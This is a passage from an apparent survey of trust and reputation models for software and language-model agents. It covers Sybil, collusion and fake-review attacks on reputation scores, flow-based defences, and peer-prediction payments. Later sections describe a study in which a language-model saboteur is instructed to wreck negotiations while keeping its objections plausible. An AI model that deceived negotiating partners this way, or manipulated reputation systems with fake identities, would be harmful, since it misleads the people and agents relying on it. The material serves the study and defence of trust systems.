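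Irissappane and colleagues tested the model on a modified version of the ART Testbed, in which agents only had to say whether a painting was high or low quality. In ten-round games with two adversarial witnesses and an honest majority, TRAVOS judged every painting correctly, while the SALE POMDP improved from 95 to 99 per cent. The SALE POMDP still earned the most, because TRAVOS paid for an opinion from every witness. When opinions cost 10 and reports on witnesses cost 1, the SALE POMDP earned more than the other four methods combined. However, a simpler planning model that asked one witness at random earned more than the SALE POMDP when a newcomer faced a single decision and some adversarial witnesses.

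Exchanging reputation reports helped here, unlike in the 2006 final. The reports had an agreed meaning, and newcomers had no experience of their own to use instead. This fits the conclusion of IAM's designers that reputation is most valuable when direct experience is hard to get and everyone understands the reports the same way.

Planning takes much more computation as the market grows. The number of possible states rises exponentially with the number of agents, and the number of possible questions rises roughly with the square of that number. With two sellers, solving the model took 9.6 seconds for two witnesses and 3,170 seconds (about 53 minutes) for ten.

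In *Scaling POMDPs For Selecting Sellers in E-markets*, Irissappane, Oliehoek and Zhang (2015) handled markets of about a hundred agents by splitting the problem into small random groups of sellers and witnesses. The buyer solves each group separately, then combines the solutions by vote to choose its next action. It keeps one set of beliefs for the whole market. Otherwise, after learning in one group that a seller was bad, it would still overrate that seller in other groups and might ask unnecessary questions. The method is approximate, so it doesn't guarantee an optimal plan.

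### Why authors' own simulations are weak evidence

Most of the evidence that one trust model beats another comes from simulations run by the model's own designers. Yu and colleagues explain that suitable real data are hard to find and that even the ART Testbed doesn't cover every condition researchers want to test, so many build their own simulated markets. They then choose the opponents, the kinds of lies, the prices and the measure of success, and any of these choices can unintentionally favour their model.

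BLADE, for example, learns what each witness's ratings mean. In its designers' tests, it coped better than TRAVOS as the share of liars grew. Irissappane and colleagues ran ten-round games with an honest majority, in which TRAVOS was right every time, while BLADE's accuracy rose from 90 to 98 per cent. In their tests of newcomers, BLADE got every answer wrong because it relies on past experience with witnesses, which newcomers lack. The two groups' results are compatible, but each set alone would suggest that a different model is better.

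Carbo and Molina-Lopez (2010), in *An extension of a fuzzy reputation agent trust model (AFRAS)*, distinguish a trust model, which forms opinions about other agents, from a trust strategy, which decides what to do with them. An agent's earnings depend on both, so they don't measure the quality of the trust model alone. The SALE POMDP earned more than TRAVOS with slightly less accurate judgments, so the result is evidence for asking fewer questions, not for a better way of estimating trust. A TRAVOS agent that stopped asking once a few reliable witnesses agreed might have closed much of the gap, but the researchers didn't test one.

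Competitions remove some of these problems, because rival teams write the agents and no team knows exactly which opponents it will face. But the results still depend on who takes part. Carbo and Molina (2015), in *Evolutionary-inspired approach to compare trust models in agent simulations*, reran the three ART competitions as series of games. After each game they replaced the agent that earned least with a copy of the one that earned most, and continued until the mix of agents stopped changing.

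| Competition | Official winner | Agent that became most common | Its final number of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | IAM | Joey | 5 of 5 |
| 2007 | IAM2 | Artgente | 10–11 of 16 |
| 2008 | Uno2008 | Connected | 7–8 of 11 |

No official winner stayed in first place. Artgente had come only sixth in the 2007 competition. In the 2006 rerun, IAM won the first game but came last in the second, after a copy of IAM replaced an agent called Sabatini. According to the IAM team's own figures, IAM had received 92 per cent of its outside opinions in the original final from Sabatini, whose appraisals were by far the most accurate available. IAM's success probably depended on having an honest expert to buy opinions from, as well as on its skill in finding one.

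Carbo and Molina claim only that their ranking measures something different from the official one, not that it is fairer. They also report that Joey came second in the official 2006 ranking, while the IAM team reports that it came last.

The learning algorithm that Teacy, Chalkiadakis and colleagues introduced in 2008 "dramatically" outperformed all previous ART finalists, according to their abstract. This is better evidence than beating opponents the designers had invented, but the designers could study the finalists in advance, and the finalists' teams could not prepare for the new algorithm. A more convincing test would have outsiders run every model with the same decision rule against many mixes of opponents. Without such tests, designers' simulations are most persuasive when they show a weakness in the designers' own model. For example, the TRAVOS team found that TRAVOS did worse than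 a fixed guess if every witness lied.

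## How do dishonest agents defeat trust scores, and what can stop them?

A dishonest agent can corrupt the reports a truster receives, the identities behind those reports, or the record of deals used to compute a score. The table groups the attacks by the assumption each one breaks.

| Attack | What the attacker corrupts | Assumption that fails | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| False praise or false blame | One witness's report | Witnesses report what they saw | Pooled evidence counts and FIRE's witness reports; TRAVOS and BLADE if the witness lies selectively |
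| Collusion | Several reports at once | Most witnesses are honest, and the liars act separately | Filters that remove outliers; payments for honest reports |
| Sybil identities | The number of identities | Each party has one identity | Any score that counts witnesses; EigenTrust, if fake peers help to compute the scores |
| Staged transactions | The record of deals | Every recorded deal is a real one between separate parties | Scores based on sales or payments; systems that accept a rating only with proof of purchase |

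Attackers often combine these methods. To promote D, its owner could create fifty fake customers, have each buy something from D with the owner's money, and then have them all praise D. The money moves between the owner's accounts, so the purchases cost only the transaction fees.

None of these attacks can change the buyer's own log of deliveries, so a buyer that uses only direct experience is safe from all of them. It is still vulnerable to a supplier that builds a good score in order to betray the buyer later.

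Designers can also make false blame harmless by having the system record only good outcomes (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009, *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*). But honest agents then can't warn others about a cheat that praises itself.

### Why a global score can't resist fake identities

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil identities, except trivial functions that rank everyone equally. Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), define both properties. A function is symmetric if swapping the names of two agents only swaps their scores, so scores depend on who rated whom, not on their names. It resists Sybil identities if an agent can't use them to catch up with an agent that ranked above it.

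For the proof, suppose a global score ranks C first and D last. D's owner creates a fake copy of every agent in the market and has the copies rate each other exactly as the originals did. The market now consists of two identical halves with no links between them. A symmetric function gives matching agents in the two halves the same score, so the owner's fake C ties with the real one. If buyers choose at random between tied suppliers, the owner gets half of C's orders. With 99 fake copies of the market, the owner would get 99 per cent of C's orders.

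This argument doesn't depend on the formula, so a cleverer way of averaging ratings wouldn't help. Limiting the number of fake identities wouldn't help either, since Loiseau notes that the result still holds if the attacker can add only one.

The result assumes that copying is free. If every rating needs a real payment to an independent party, the attack is still possible but may be too expensive. An authority that checks identities would stop it. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), John Douceur had already shown that preventing Sybil attacks without such an authority requires unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination.

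The result does not apply to EigenTrust because EigenTrust uses pre-trusted peers. Everyone sees the same scores, but those scores would change if a pre-trusted peer and a stranger swapped names. Without pre-trusted peers, the algorithm would be symmetric, and an attacker could exploit it by copying the network.

### Trust as a flow

A score can also escape the result if the truster computes it from its own position in the network. Suppose each link has a capacity, the largest amount that one agent will risk on another. The buyer allows $10 for customer X and $5 for customer Y. X allows $4 for D, and Y allows $8. The buyer's trust in D is the most that can flow to D along these links:

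through X: the smaller of 10 and 4, which is 4

through Y: the smaller of 5 and 8, which is 5

total: 9

Now D's owner creates 1,000 fake customers, each with a $1,000 link to D. The flow is still 9, because no honest agent has a link to any of the fakes. If a fake persuades X to allow it $3, the flow rises to 12, however many other fakes there are. If it persuades Y instead, the flow stays at 9, because the buyer's $5 link to Y is already full.

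Copying the market doesn't work either. The copy contains a fake buyer that trusts the fake C, but the real buyer has no link to any agent in the copy, so they all score zero.

Every path from an honest agent to the attacker's identities has to cross a link that some honest agent extended to one of them. These links form a cut, and the flow can't exceed their total capacity, no matter how many identities the attacker adds behind the cut or how much it inflates the links there.

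Loiseau adds that this stops an agent from raising its own score but not from improving its rank. Suppose the buyer allows $3 for supplier V and $1 for supplier W, and V allows $3 for W. The flow to W is 4 and the flow to V is 3. V can split itself into two identities, so that one receives the buyer's trust and the other, which nobody trusts, holds the link to W. The flow to W then drops to 1, and V ranks first without raising its own score. PathRank, which ranks agents by their shortest path from the truster, prevents this because any agent whose shortest path runs through V already ranks below V.

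### Flow scores on real payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests flow scores on 66 million payments that software agents made between March and August 2026 through x402, a protocol for paying for online services automatically. The method starts from the suppliers a buyer already pays, moves to those suppliers' other customers, and then to the other suppliers those customers pay. A fake customer can therefore influence the buyer only by paying a supplier the buyer already uses. The paper proves that an attacker can't raise its rating above the amount it spends this way.

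The test used 813 buyers that later tried a new supplier, and measured how often each method had ranked that supplier first. The strict flow score did so for only about 5 per cent of buyers. This score can't exceed what the buyer has spent, so many suppliers reach the same limit, and 78 per cent of buyers had ties. A looser version, which increases the capacity when several customers use the same supplier, ranked the new supplier first for about 23 per cent. Counting how many customers the buyer and the supplier share worked about as well, but is much easier to manipulate. Taking first place for all 813 buyers would cost an attacker $358 under the simple count and $8,259 under the looser flow score.

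The second figure is 20 per cent of everything these buyers had spent, but that average is misleading. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could take first place on that buyer's list for $291, or 2.3 per cent of the buyer's spending. An attacker that chooses its victims would probably target the largest buyer first.

The proof also assumes that the attacker runs none of the suppliers the buyer already uses. If it runs one, its fake customers can pay that supplier and the attacker keeps the money. More fundamentally, a payment doesn't show that the outcome was good. Just over half of the buyer–supplier pairs in the data had only one payment. Some of those buyers may have been unhappy and gone elsewhere, but their payments still count in the supplier's favour.

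### AgentValve

Flow can limit losses directly as well as rank suppliers. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) uses it to decide whether a payment may go ahead. A program on a blockchain stores the capacity of every link. When the buyer wants to pay D, it submits one or more paths from itself to D. The program checks that the paths can carry the full amount, makes the payment, and reserves the capacity it uses on each link. Other payments can't use that capacity while it is reserved.

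The buyer then reports how the deal went:

- After a good report, the program releases the reserved capacity and adds a direct link from the buyer to D, worth the amount of the payment.
- After a neutral report, or none before the deadline, it only releases the capacity.
- After a bad report, it destroys the reserved capacity for good.

Zhang and colleagues prove that honest agents' total possible loss at any moment, across all the attacker's identities, is at most the total capacity of the links from honest agents to dishonest ones.

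The supplier that makes twenty good deliveries worth $10 each before cheating on a $1,000 order gets a direct link of $200 from the buyer's good reports. A trust score alone doesn't limit the buyer's loss, but AgentValve would refuse the $1,000 order unless other agents' links could carry the remaining $800, so the buyer would probably lose no more than $200.

But the guarantee applies only to a single moment, so losses can add up over time. A cheat can earn more capacity by making more good deliveries and then cheat again. If the buyer discovers the fraud only after the deadline, the program has already released the capacity, and the cheat can use it on the next victim. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

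A dishonest buyer can also pay through honest agents and then submit bad reports to destroy the capacity on their links. It first needs a link into the honest part of the network, which it can get only by paying honest suppliers. If a path can have at most H links, the buyer can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of honest capacity for each dollar it has paid them. A lower H reduces this damage but also prevents many honest payments, as the table shows for 100 randomly chosen payments on a network built from Ethereum transactions.

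| Most links in a path | Most paths per payment | Payments allowed | Most honest capacity destroyed per dollar paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 13% | $1 |
| 6 | 4 | 41% | $5 |
| 10 | 8 | 50% | $9 |

Even with no limits on the paths, 44 per cent of the payments would have been impossible, because the links between honest agents were too few or too small. The network had 1,055 agents and 1,628 links. On an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six links each, every payment was possible under the most generous limits. AgentValve's usefulness therefore depends on whether real markets become that well connected, which nobody knows yet.

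When Zhang and colleagues tested the program with up to 10,000 fake identities, exposure stayed the same, while under two simple global scores it grew in proportion to the number of fake identities. This confirms that the program does what the proof requires. The tests held links from honest agents fixed, so they provide little evidence about how an attacker would win those links.

Cost is another obstacle. Processing a simple payment on Ethereum costs about $0.04 to $0.21, and the later report costs extra, while the median payment in the x402 data was only $0.01. So AgentValve makes more sense for ordering parts than for buying a single answer from an online service.

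The network also needs a starting point, so AgentValve assumes a set of honest agents, called TrustRoots, that hold the first links. They have the same role as EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers, and Zhang and colleagues likewise assume they are honest.

### Paying witnesses to tell the truth

Flow limits the harm a false report can do, but it gives witnesses no reason to be honest. A market operator could pay for honest reports if it could check them, but it usually can't see what a customer received.

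Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed peer prediction, a method of checking reports against each other, in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. The method appeared in *Management Science* in 2005.

Paying witnesses for agreeing with each other doesn't ensure that they report honestly. Suppose half of all suppliers are good and satisfy a customer 85 per cent of the time, while the rest do so 45 per cent of the time. After a bad delivery, a customer should think less of the supplier but still put the probability that the next customer will be satisfied at 0.54. If the operator paid the customer for matching the next report, the customer could therefore expect to earn more by falsely reporting a good delivery.

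Peer prediction instead pays a witness for how well its report predicts another witness's report. The operator works out the prediction. If the first witness reports a good delivery, the probability that the second will do so is 0.71, and if the first reports a bad one, it is 0.54. The operator then scores the prediction with a rule such as

score = ln(probability that the prediction gave to what the second witness reported)

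Rules of this kind, known as strictly proper scoring rules, give the highest expected score to whoever states its real beliefs. After a bad delivery, the witness really does believe 0.54. An honest report has an expected score of

0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69

and a false report of a good delivery has one of

0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

Each witness therefore does best by being honest as long as the other is honest too, so honesty by both is an equilibrium. The operator can add a constant to make the payments positive, and multiply them to compensate witnesses for the effort of reporting or to outweigh what they would gain by lying. But if C would earn $1,000 by ruining D's reputation, the payments would have to be very large.

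The calculation also assumes that quality is fixed and that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Miller and colleagues had products in mind, and they warn that if a seller deliberately varies its service, one customer's experience may no longer help predict the next customer's.

### When everybody tells the same lie

Honesty is only one of the equilibria. If every witness says "good" whatever happened, each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, and a single witness who switched to "bad" would score −0.62. Honest witnesses average −0.63, so they would all score higher by agreeing to always say "good". Always saying "bad" is also an equilibrium, though in this example it gives witnesses a lower score than honesty does.

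Loiseau calls these equilibria less likely. That may be true of people who rate restaurants, but software agents can calculate which strategy benefits them most, and one owner may run many of them.

Jurca and Faltings show in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* how customers can collude to exploit payments meant to reward honest feedback. In one example, a customer rates a plumber and is paid only if another customer's report agrees, $2.62 for a bad report and $1.54 for a good one. The plumber does good work 75 per cent of the time. The customer expects the other report to be good with a probability of 0.87 after a good job and 0.39 after a bad one. Honesty pays best in both cases and earns about $1.40 on average. But if all the customers always report bad work, they each earn $2.62.

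Every such payment scheme has this weakness if it compares each report with only one other, so Jurca and Faltings compare each report with several. With four customers, they pay $12.37 for a bad report if exactly one of the other three is good, and $6.29 for a good report if exactly two of the others are good. If all four agree, nobody gets paid, but a customer that disagrees with three identical reports gets a tiny payment, so everyone has a reason to abandon a common lie. Honest customers now earn about $1.82 on average, so preventing this kind of collusion costs the operator roughly 30 per cent more.

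How well this works depends on what the colluders can do:

- If they can only agree on one strategy that everyone follows, enough comparison reports can make honesty the only equilibrium.
- If all the witnesses can collude and take different roles, some saying "good" and some "bad", a lying equilibrium always exists, though the operator can often make it unprofitable.
- If they can compare notes after their deliveries, no payment scheme can make honesty strictly better for everyone.
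- If at most half collude and the rest are honest, payments can make honesty the best choice whatever the other colluders do. Above half, this is impossible.

In 5,000 randomly generated examples, the cost rose steeply once the scheme had to resist more than about a third of the witnesses. Jurca and Faltings therefore suggest a third as the practical limit.

One party may run several fake identities and pool the payments they receive for reports. Suitable payments can still make honest reporting its most profitable choice, provided the other witnesses are honest. However, a party that earns money from each report has a reason to create more identities and stage more purchases, so the operator would need some control over who may report.

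### How much can a truster learn in the worst case?

Most tests of trust models use a few simple kinds of lie, and a model that withstands those may fail against others. Wang, Muller, Liu and Zhang used information theory to study how much a truster can still learn when unfair ratings do as much damage as possible.

A small calculation shows why the worst lie isn't the obvious one. Suppose a delivery was equally likely to be good or bad, and the buyer asks a witness about it without knowing whether the witness is honest. If the report is false with probability x, it gives the buyer

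1 + x × log₂ x + (1 − x) × log₂(1 − x)

bits of information, where 1 bit would settle the question.

| Share of witnesses that are dishonest | Information if they always lie | Information if they choose the worst strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

When most witnesses always lie, the buyer can reverse what it hears, so liars do more harm by sometimes telling the truth. If 80 per cent of witnesses are dishonest and each lies 62.5 per cent of the time, half of all reports are false and the buyer learns nothing from a report.

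Witnesses that decided each report by a coin flip would have been a worse case than the TRAVOS test in which all witnesses inverted their evidence, because even BLADE could have learned nothing from their reports.

Asking more witnesses helps only if fewer than half of their answers are false. If each of twenty witnesses independently gives a false answer 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a single witness. If half of the answers are false, the majority is no better than a guess.

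A buyer that keeps a record of each witness can do better, because it can learn which ones are honest. D's owner wants the buyer to order from D, whereas the worst case assumes a liar who wants to leave the buyer as uninformed as possible. The most effective lie for winning orders is probably plain praise, which is easier to recognise than a careful mixture of truth and falsehood.

### Who do strict defences exclude?

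Strict defences can also exclude honest agents that look unusual. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* notes that many methods that search a network for fake identities assume honest agents are well connected to each other and have few links to the fakes. A small group of honest suppliers that trade mostly among themselves would look much like a group of fakes, so an operator that lowers its tolerance for suspicious groups will exclude more of both.

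Peer prediction can also discourage a minority from reporting honestly. Suppose D serves large customers well and small ones badly, and a small customer knows this. After a bad delivery, it still expects the next report to be good with a probability of 0.9, because most of D's customers are large. Under the earlier scoring rule, its expected score is −0.64 if it reports honestly and −0.43 if it falsely reports a good delivery. The customer therefore expects a better score for hiding the information that other small customers need. The operator could avoid this by comparing small customers' reports only with each other, if it knew that size mattered.

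*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) describes a system that guarantees protection to every group of honest users at once. Groups with incompatible tastes can use the same system, and each can treat the others as malicious without losing its own protection. The most a user can lose to manipulation doesn't depend on how many users there are, and it grows more slowly than the user's number of interactions. Users still suffer these losses while the system learns whom they can rely on, so a buyer that makes only a few purchases may benefit little.

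Newcomers have the hardest time. In Anduin, a new supplier has no rating until some other customer has paid it, and a buyer with no payments can't compute ratings for anyone. In AgentValve, D could buy its first link from a TrustRoot by paying a fee equal to the link's capacity. This deters a cheat, which would have to pay $50 for the chance to steal $50. But an honest supplier doesn't get the fee back either, so $1,000 of capacity would cost it $1,000. A refundable deposit of the same size would cost only the lost interest. With a nonrefundable fee, an honest supplier would do better to buy a small link and earn the rest through good deliveries, starting with orders within that link's capacity.

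## Can language-model agents judge their peers from experience?

The buyer in the running example can tell when a delivery has gone wrong, because parts are missing or don't fit. But language-model agents often deal with each other through conversation, which isn't labeled as good or bad. If a supplier's agent turns down three offers and accepts the fourth, it may have been bargaining honestly or stalling. The truster has to decide which before it can count the outcome, and a trust formula can't correct the mistake if it decides wrongly.

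Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, give a small example of such a misreading. They used GPT-4o and three other models of its generation to assess trust between a professor and a prospective doctoral student from a series of dialogues. GPT-4o detected that trust fell after the student missed a second deadline without asking for help. But it also produced a false report that the professor had told the student to include a clear methodological approach. A truster relying on this report might wrongly mark the student down for ignoring that advice.

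This pilot study used models that are now old. Still, conversations may contain evidence that a log of outcomes lacks. Castelfranchi and Falcone's account of trust requires knowing why a trustee failed, and a language model can at least read the trustee's explanation.

### A negotiation with a hidden saboteur

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can learn whom to trust from a series of negotiations. In each game, five parties (a delivery company, the city's transport department, a privacy group, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board) negotiate over a project, such as a permit for small freight depots in a city. A deal consists of one of four options on each of five issues, so there are 1,024 possible deals. Each party has private scores for the options and a private minimum, which is what it receives if the talks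 fail. In the main setting, only eight to ten deals give every honest party at least its minimum.

The parties take turns proposing a deal, and the others vote on it. A deal needs four of the five votes, including the proposer's own. The game ends without a deal if none passes in 15 rounds.

The aviation board is a saboteur that does best if the talks fail and is instructed to keep its objections plausible. In the main setting, two of the four honest parties are hard bargainers, instructed to reject deals that barely exceed their minimum, and the other two are pragmatic. A second setting has one hard bargainer, three pragmatic parties and new private scores.

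The same five parties play 20 different games in a row, and the researchers ran this series ten times under each condition. Agents carry only a private trust score for each of the other parties from one game to the next, not transcripts. Each score starts at 0.5.

### From a transcript to a score

After each game, every agent reads the public transcript and updates its scores in one of three ways.

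With the beta method, the model only counts good and bad events. A good event is a party accepting an offer that meets its own stated conditions. A bad event is, for example, a party demanding an option, getting it, and then rejecting the deal for a new and conflicting reason. Simply refusing a deal doesn't count against anyone. A program then divides each count by their total, so that each game adds one unit of evidence however many events the model counted, and computes a beta score with a forgetting factor of 0.9. If the model reports three good events and one bad one in the first game, the program adds 0.75 and 0.25, and the score becomes 1.75/3, or 0.58.

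With the rubric, the model calculates five measures of obstruction. These include how often a party helped block a deal that needed only one more vote, how much support its own proposals received, and how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities. The model chooses how to weight the measures and combines them into a signal between 0 and 1. The new score is 70 per cent of the old score plus 30 per cent of the signal.

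With the free-form method, the model decides what to look for and gives the signal directly. It updates the score as it does with the rubric.

Sarker and colleagues counted an assessment as correct if the agent gave the saboteur a lower score than every other party. An agent that ranked its four counterparts at random would be correct 25 per cent of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct assessments over all 20 games in the main setting. Each range covers agents with and without guidance on how to use their scores.

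| Model | Beta | Rubric | Free-form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | within 89.5–95.4 | 74.0–76.9 | 97.8–98.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | within 89.5–95.4 | 95.5–97.4 | 75.1–89.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92.9–97.4 | 93.6–96.3 | 94.0–96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 97.8–98.0 | 92.5–96.8 | 95.8–99.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning | 74.4–81.9 | 89.8–93.5 | 92.8–97.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning | 88.0–91.0 | 53.6–66.8 | 47.5–57.1 |

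These agents can learn quickly from experience. By the fifth game, Gemini and Grok were right in at least 82.5 per cent of assessments, whichever method they used.

A correct ranking doesn't guarantee meaningful scores. Under the beta method, Gemini and Grok gave honest parties an average of 0.75 to 0.80, but they gave the saboteur 0.42 to 0.51. They reported much less bad evidence about the saboteur than good evidence about the others. A newcomer would start at 0.50, so an agent using these scores could hardly tell it from a party that had tried to wreck 20 negotiations.

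### Knowing whom to trust without acting on it

The researchers then compared agents that had scores with agents that had none. Some of the agents with scores received only a short definition of what the scores meant. Others also received guidance that an acceptable deal backed by trusted parties is probably close to the best they can get, and that they should stop trying to win over a party whose vote is already lost.

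Sarker and colleagues focused on Gemini and Grok with reasoning. DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning reached a deal in about 95 per cent of games without scores, which left little room for improvement. The models without reasoning often accepted deals that were worse for them than no deal. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in a deal when Gemini and Grok used free-form scores, and in two controls.

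| Condition | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Grok, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer | Grok, one hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 47.0 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 45.5 |
| Scores only | 47.0 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 45.0 |
| Scores and guidance | 47.0 | 53.5 | 52.5 | 68.5 |
| Every score fixed at 0.5, with guidance | 41.5 | 36.5 | 31.0 | 49.0 |
| Random scores, with guidance | 46.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 | 55.5 |

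Scores alone did not significantly raise agreement for either model, whichever method produced them. With guidance, Grok's agreement rose by 12 points in the main setting and by 23 points in the setting with one hard bargainer. Gemini identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok with this method, but its agreement did not rise in the main setting. In the hard-bargainer setting it rose by 16 points, though scores alone had already produced most of that gain.

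The guidance contains good negotiating advice, so the controls test whether it would have worked without the scores. When every score stayed at 0.5, agreement was lower than with no scores in three of the four cases. When the scores were random and changed before every game, agreement never differed from the no-score level by a statistically significant amount. Real scores therefore seem to matter. However, with random scores, agreement still rose 10 points for Grok in the setting with one hard bargainer. That may be chance, but some of the 23-point gain could also come from the advice.

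Guidance might have helped by improving the scores or by improving how agents used them. To separate these effects, the researchers gave guided Grok agents the scores that Grok had formed without guidance. In the setting with one hard bargainer, agreement rose from 35.5 to 66.0 per cent with beta scores, from 37.0 to 65.0 with the rubric and from 45.0 to 61.5 with free-form scores. Letting the agents form new scores under guidance changed these figures by at most 7 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. So nearly all of the gain came from better use of the scores. In the main setting, agreement rose by only 3.5 to 8 points with the reused scores, an increase that could be due to chance.

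Sarker and colleagues call the unused value the trust-agreement gap. They define it as the difference between the agreement rate a model reaches with its scores and the highest rate it could reach with the same scores under any instruction. Nobody can try every instruction, so the replay gives only a minimum for the gap. For Grok with one hard bargainer, better use of the scores would have avoided at least 30 to 47 per cent of the failures. The minimum is large for the beta method partly because Grok agents with beta scores and no guidance reached so few deals, fewer than agents with no scores.

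Most of the failures were near misses, in which a hard bargainer and the saboteur both rejected a deal that would have satisfied every honest party. This happened in about 90 per cent of the games that Gemini agents with scores failed to settle in the main setting, and in up to 48 per cent of Grok's. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur. But a deal can survive only one rejection, and the saboteur always rejects, so every honest party has to accept for the deal to pass. The hard bargainers mentioned this in their private reasoning in only 0.8 per cent of cases.

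Agents did respond to the scores in a simpler way, by accepting fewer proposals from parties they distrusted. That is sensible, but to reach a deal, they needed to use a low score to predict how the saboteur would vote on other parties' proposals.

The researchers had also told the hard bargainers to hold out and ignore pressure, so some of the gap may reflect obedience rather than poor reasoning. Gemini set its trust scores aside in 74 to 94 per cent of its decisive rejections, compared with 10 to 16 per cent for Grok. Gemini may have given more weight to the instruction to bargain hard. A language model might also make better use of a one-line note, such as "the aviation board rejects everything", than of a numerical score, but the study did not test this.

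### Should the model give the score or only the evidence?

In the beta method, the model reads the transcript and a fixed rule does the arithmetic, while in the free-form method the model does both.

The fixed rule did about as well in the negotiations. The beta method differed significantly from the other two in only one of 16 comparisons of agreement and the honest parties' gains among Gemini and Grok agents with the same guidance. It was also the only method that identified the saboteur at least 89 per cent of the time for both models. Sarker and colleagues conclude that beta is the safest choice when nobody knows which method suits a model. This seems right for the four models with reasoning, but beta was the worst of the three methods for Grok without reasoning.

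A fixed rule also makes scores easier to compare. Free-form agents changed the weights of their criteria after almost every game, moving about 30 per cent of the weight to different criteria on average, so a score of 0.6 may measure different things from one game to the next. Scores also varied with the agents' own roles. With free-form scores and guidance, Grok's hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average of 0.56, while its pragmatic agents gave it 0.31. The hard bargainers often took constant rejection to mean that the saboteur was predictable and reliable, whereas the pragmatic agents took it as unwillingness to cooperate. With the beta method, scores never differed between roles by more than about 0.06. However, each party always had the same role, so something else about the parties could explain part of the difference.

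The beta instructions' exact definitions of good and bad evidence probably help, but a definition can be wrong. For example, when two parties reject a deal that could have survived one rejection, the rubric assigns them equal blame, even if one is a saboteur and the other has an honest objection. Gemini's rubric scores ranked an honest party below the saboteur in about 10 per cent of comparisons. When Gemini's agents voted on a distrusted party's proposal, that party was usually an honest hard bargainer, not the saboteur.

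If a buyer uses a language model to read its correspondence with suppliers, it seems better by default to have the model count events and a program compute the score. The buyer can check each reported event against the transcript, and it can change the forgetting factor or the prior later without having the model judge everything again. But the program can't detect an event that the model invented. Sarker and colleagues also lose useful information when they scale the counts, because a game with one doubtful event weighs as much as a game with ten clear ones.

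### When confident peers are wrong

In the negotiation study, agents formed opinions of each other from scratch. When agents answer questions together, however, they can see their peers' answers before giving their own, so they risk being swayed by wrong ones. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which language models abandoned correct answers to follow a majority or a confident peer.

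In one of their examples, four peers answer a question about which property of a sound stays the same when it enters a denser medium. One correctly answers frequency. The other three choose wavelength, resonance and direction, each with a paragraph of explanation. The peer that chose direction calls its answer "the absolute, undeniable truth of acoustics". An agent that doesn't know the physics could easily mistake this confidence for knowledge, so it would do better to consider which of the four has usually been right.

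Zhou and colleagues first tested whether models do this without special help. They trained two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Each model saw a new question, two peers' answers to it, and five earlier questions that the same peers had answered. During training, one peer was always right and the other always wrong. The researchers then ran two tests. In one, the peers swapped roles on the new question, so the peer with the good history was now wrong. In the other, both peers were wrong. The table shows the percentage of mathematics questions that Qwen answered correctly.

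| Peers on the new question | Qwen sees only their answers | Qwen also sees their reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One right, one wrong, as in training | 73.0 | 86.5 |
| Roles swapped | 62.2 | 81.1 |
| Both wrong | 5.4 | 48.7 |

Swapping the peers' roles lowered Qwen's accuracy by only 5 to 11 points. The drop would have been much larger if Qwen had relied on the peers' histories, so it was mostly judging the new answers on their own merits. When both peers were wrong and gave no reasons, Qwen was right only 5.4 per cent of the time, compared with 64.9 per cent for a version trained without peers.

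The training encouraged this apparently severe conformity. One peer was right on every training question, so a model could earn the full reward by choosing between the two answers without working out its own. The test shows that rewarding correct answers can teach this habit, but it is weaker evidence about how often untrained models give in to their peers.

### Learning to judge peers from their past answers

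Zhou and colleagues' method, Epistemic Context Learning, forces the model to take the history into account by splitting the task into two stages. In the first, the model receives only the peers' past answers. It summarizes how reliable they are and, in one version, names the most trustworthy peer. In the second, it receives this summary, the new question and the new answers, but not the history. The first-stage assessment of a peer therefore can't depend on how convincing that peer's latest answer sounds.

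Reinforcement learning then trains the two stages separately. The first stage earns a reward of 1 for naming the reliable peer and 0 otherwise, and the second earns a reward for a correct final answer. When a single model saw everything at once and received both rewards, accuracy on the mathematics questions fell from 73.0 to 62.2 per cent. The model had learned to guess the reliable peer from the new answers.

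The main tests used four peers and two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro (many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). In the harder version, all four peers were copies of one model. One copy always argued for the correct answer, while the other three argued for wrong answers with small errors. The researchers trained Qwen 3-4B and Qwen 3-8B and used the larger models without additional training. The table gives percentages for MMLU-Pro when the model saw the peers' answers without their reasoning.

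| Model | Named the reliable peer | Correct answers without history | Correct answers with the two stages | With the two stages, when the reliable peer turns wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 96.7 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 63.3 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 86.7 | 71.1 | 83.3 | 62.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 87.8 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.9 | 84.4 | 87.8 | 78.9 |
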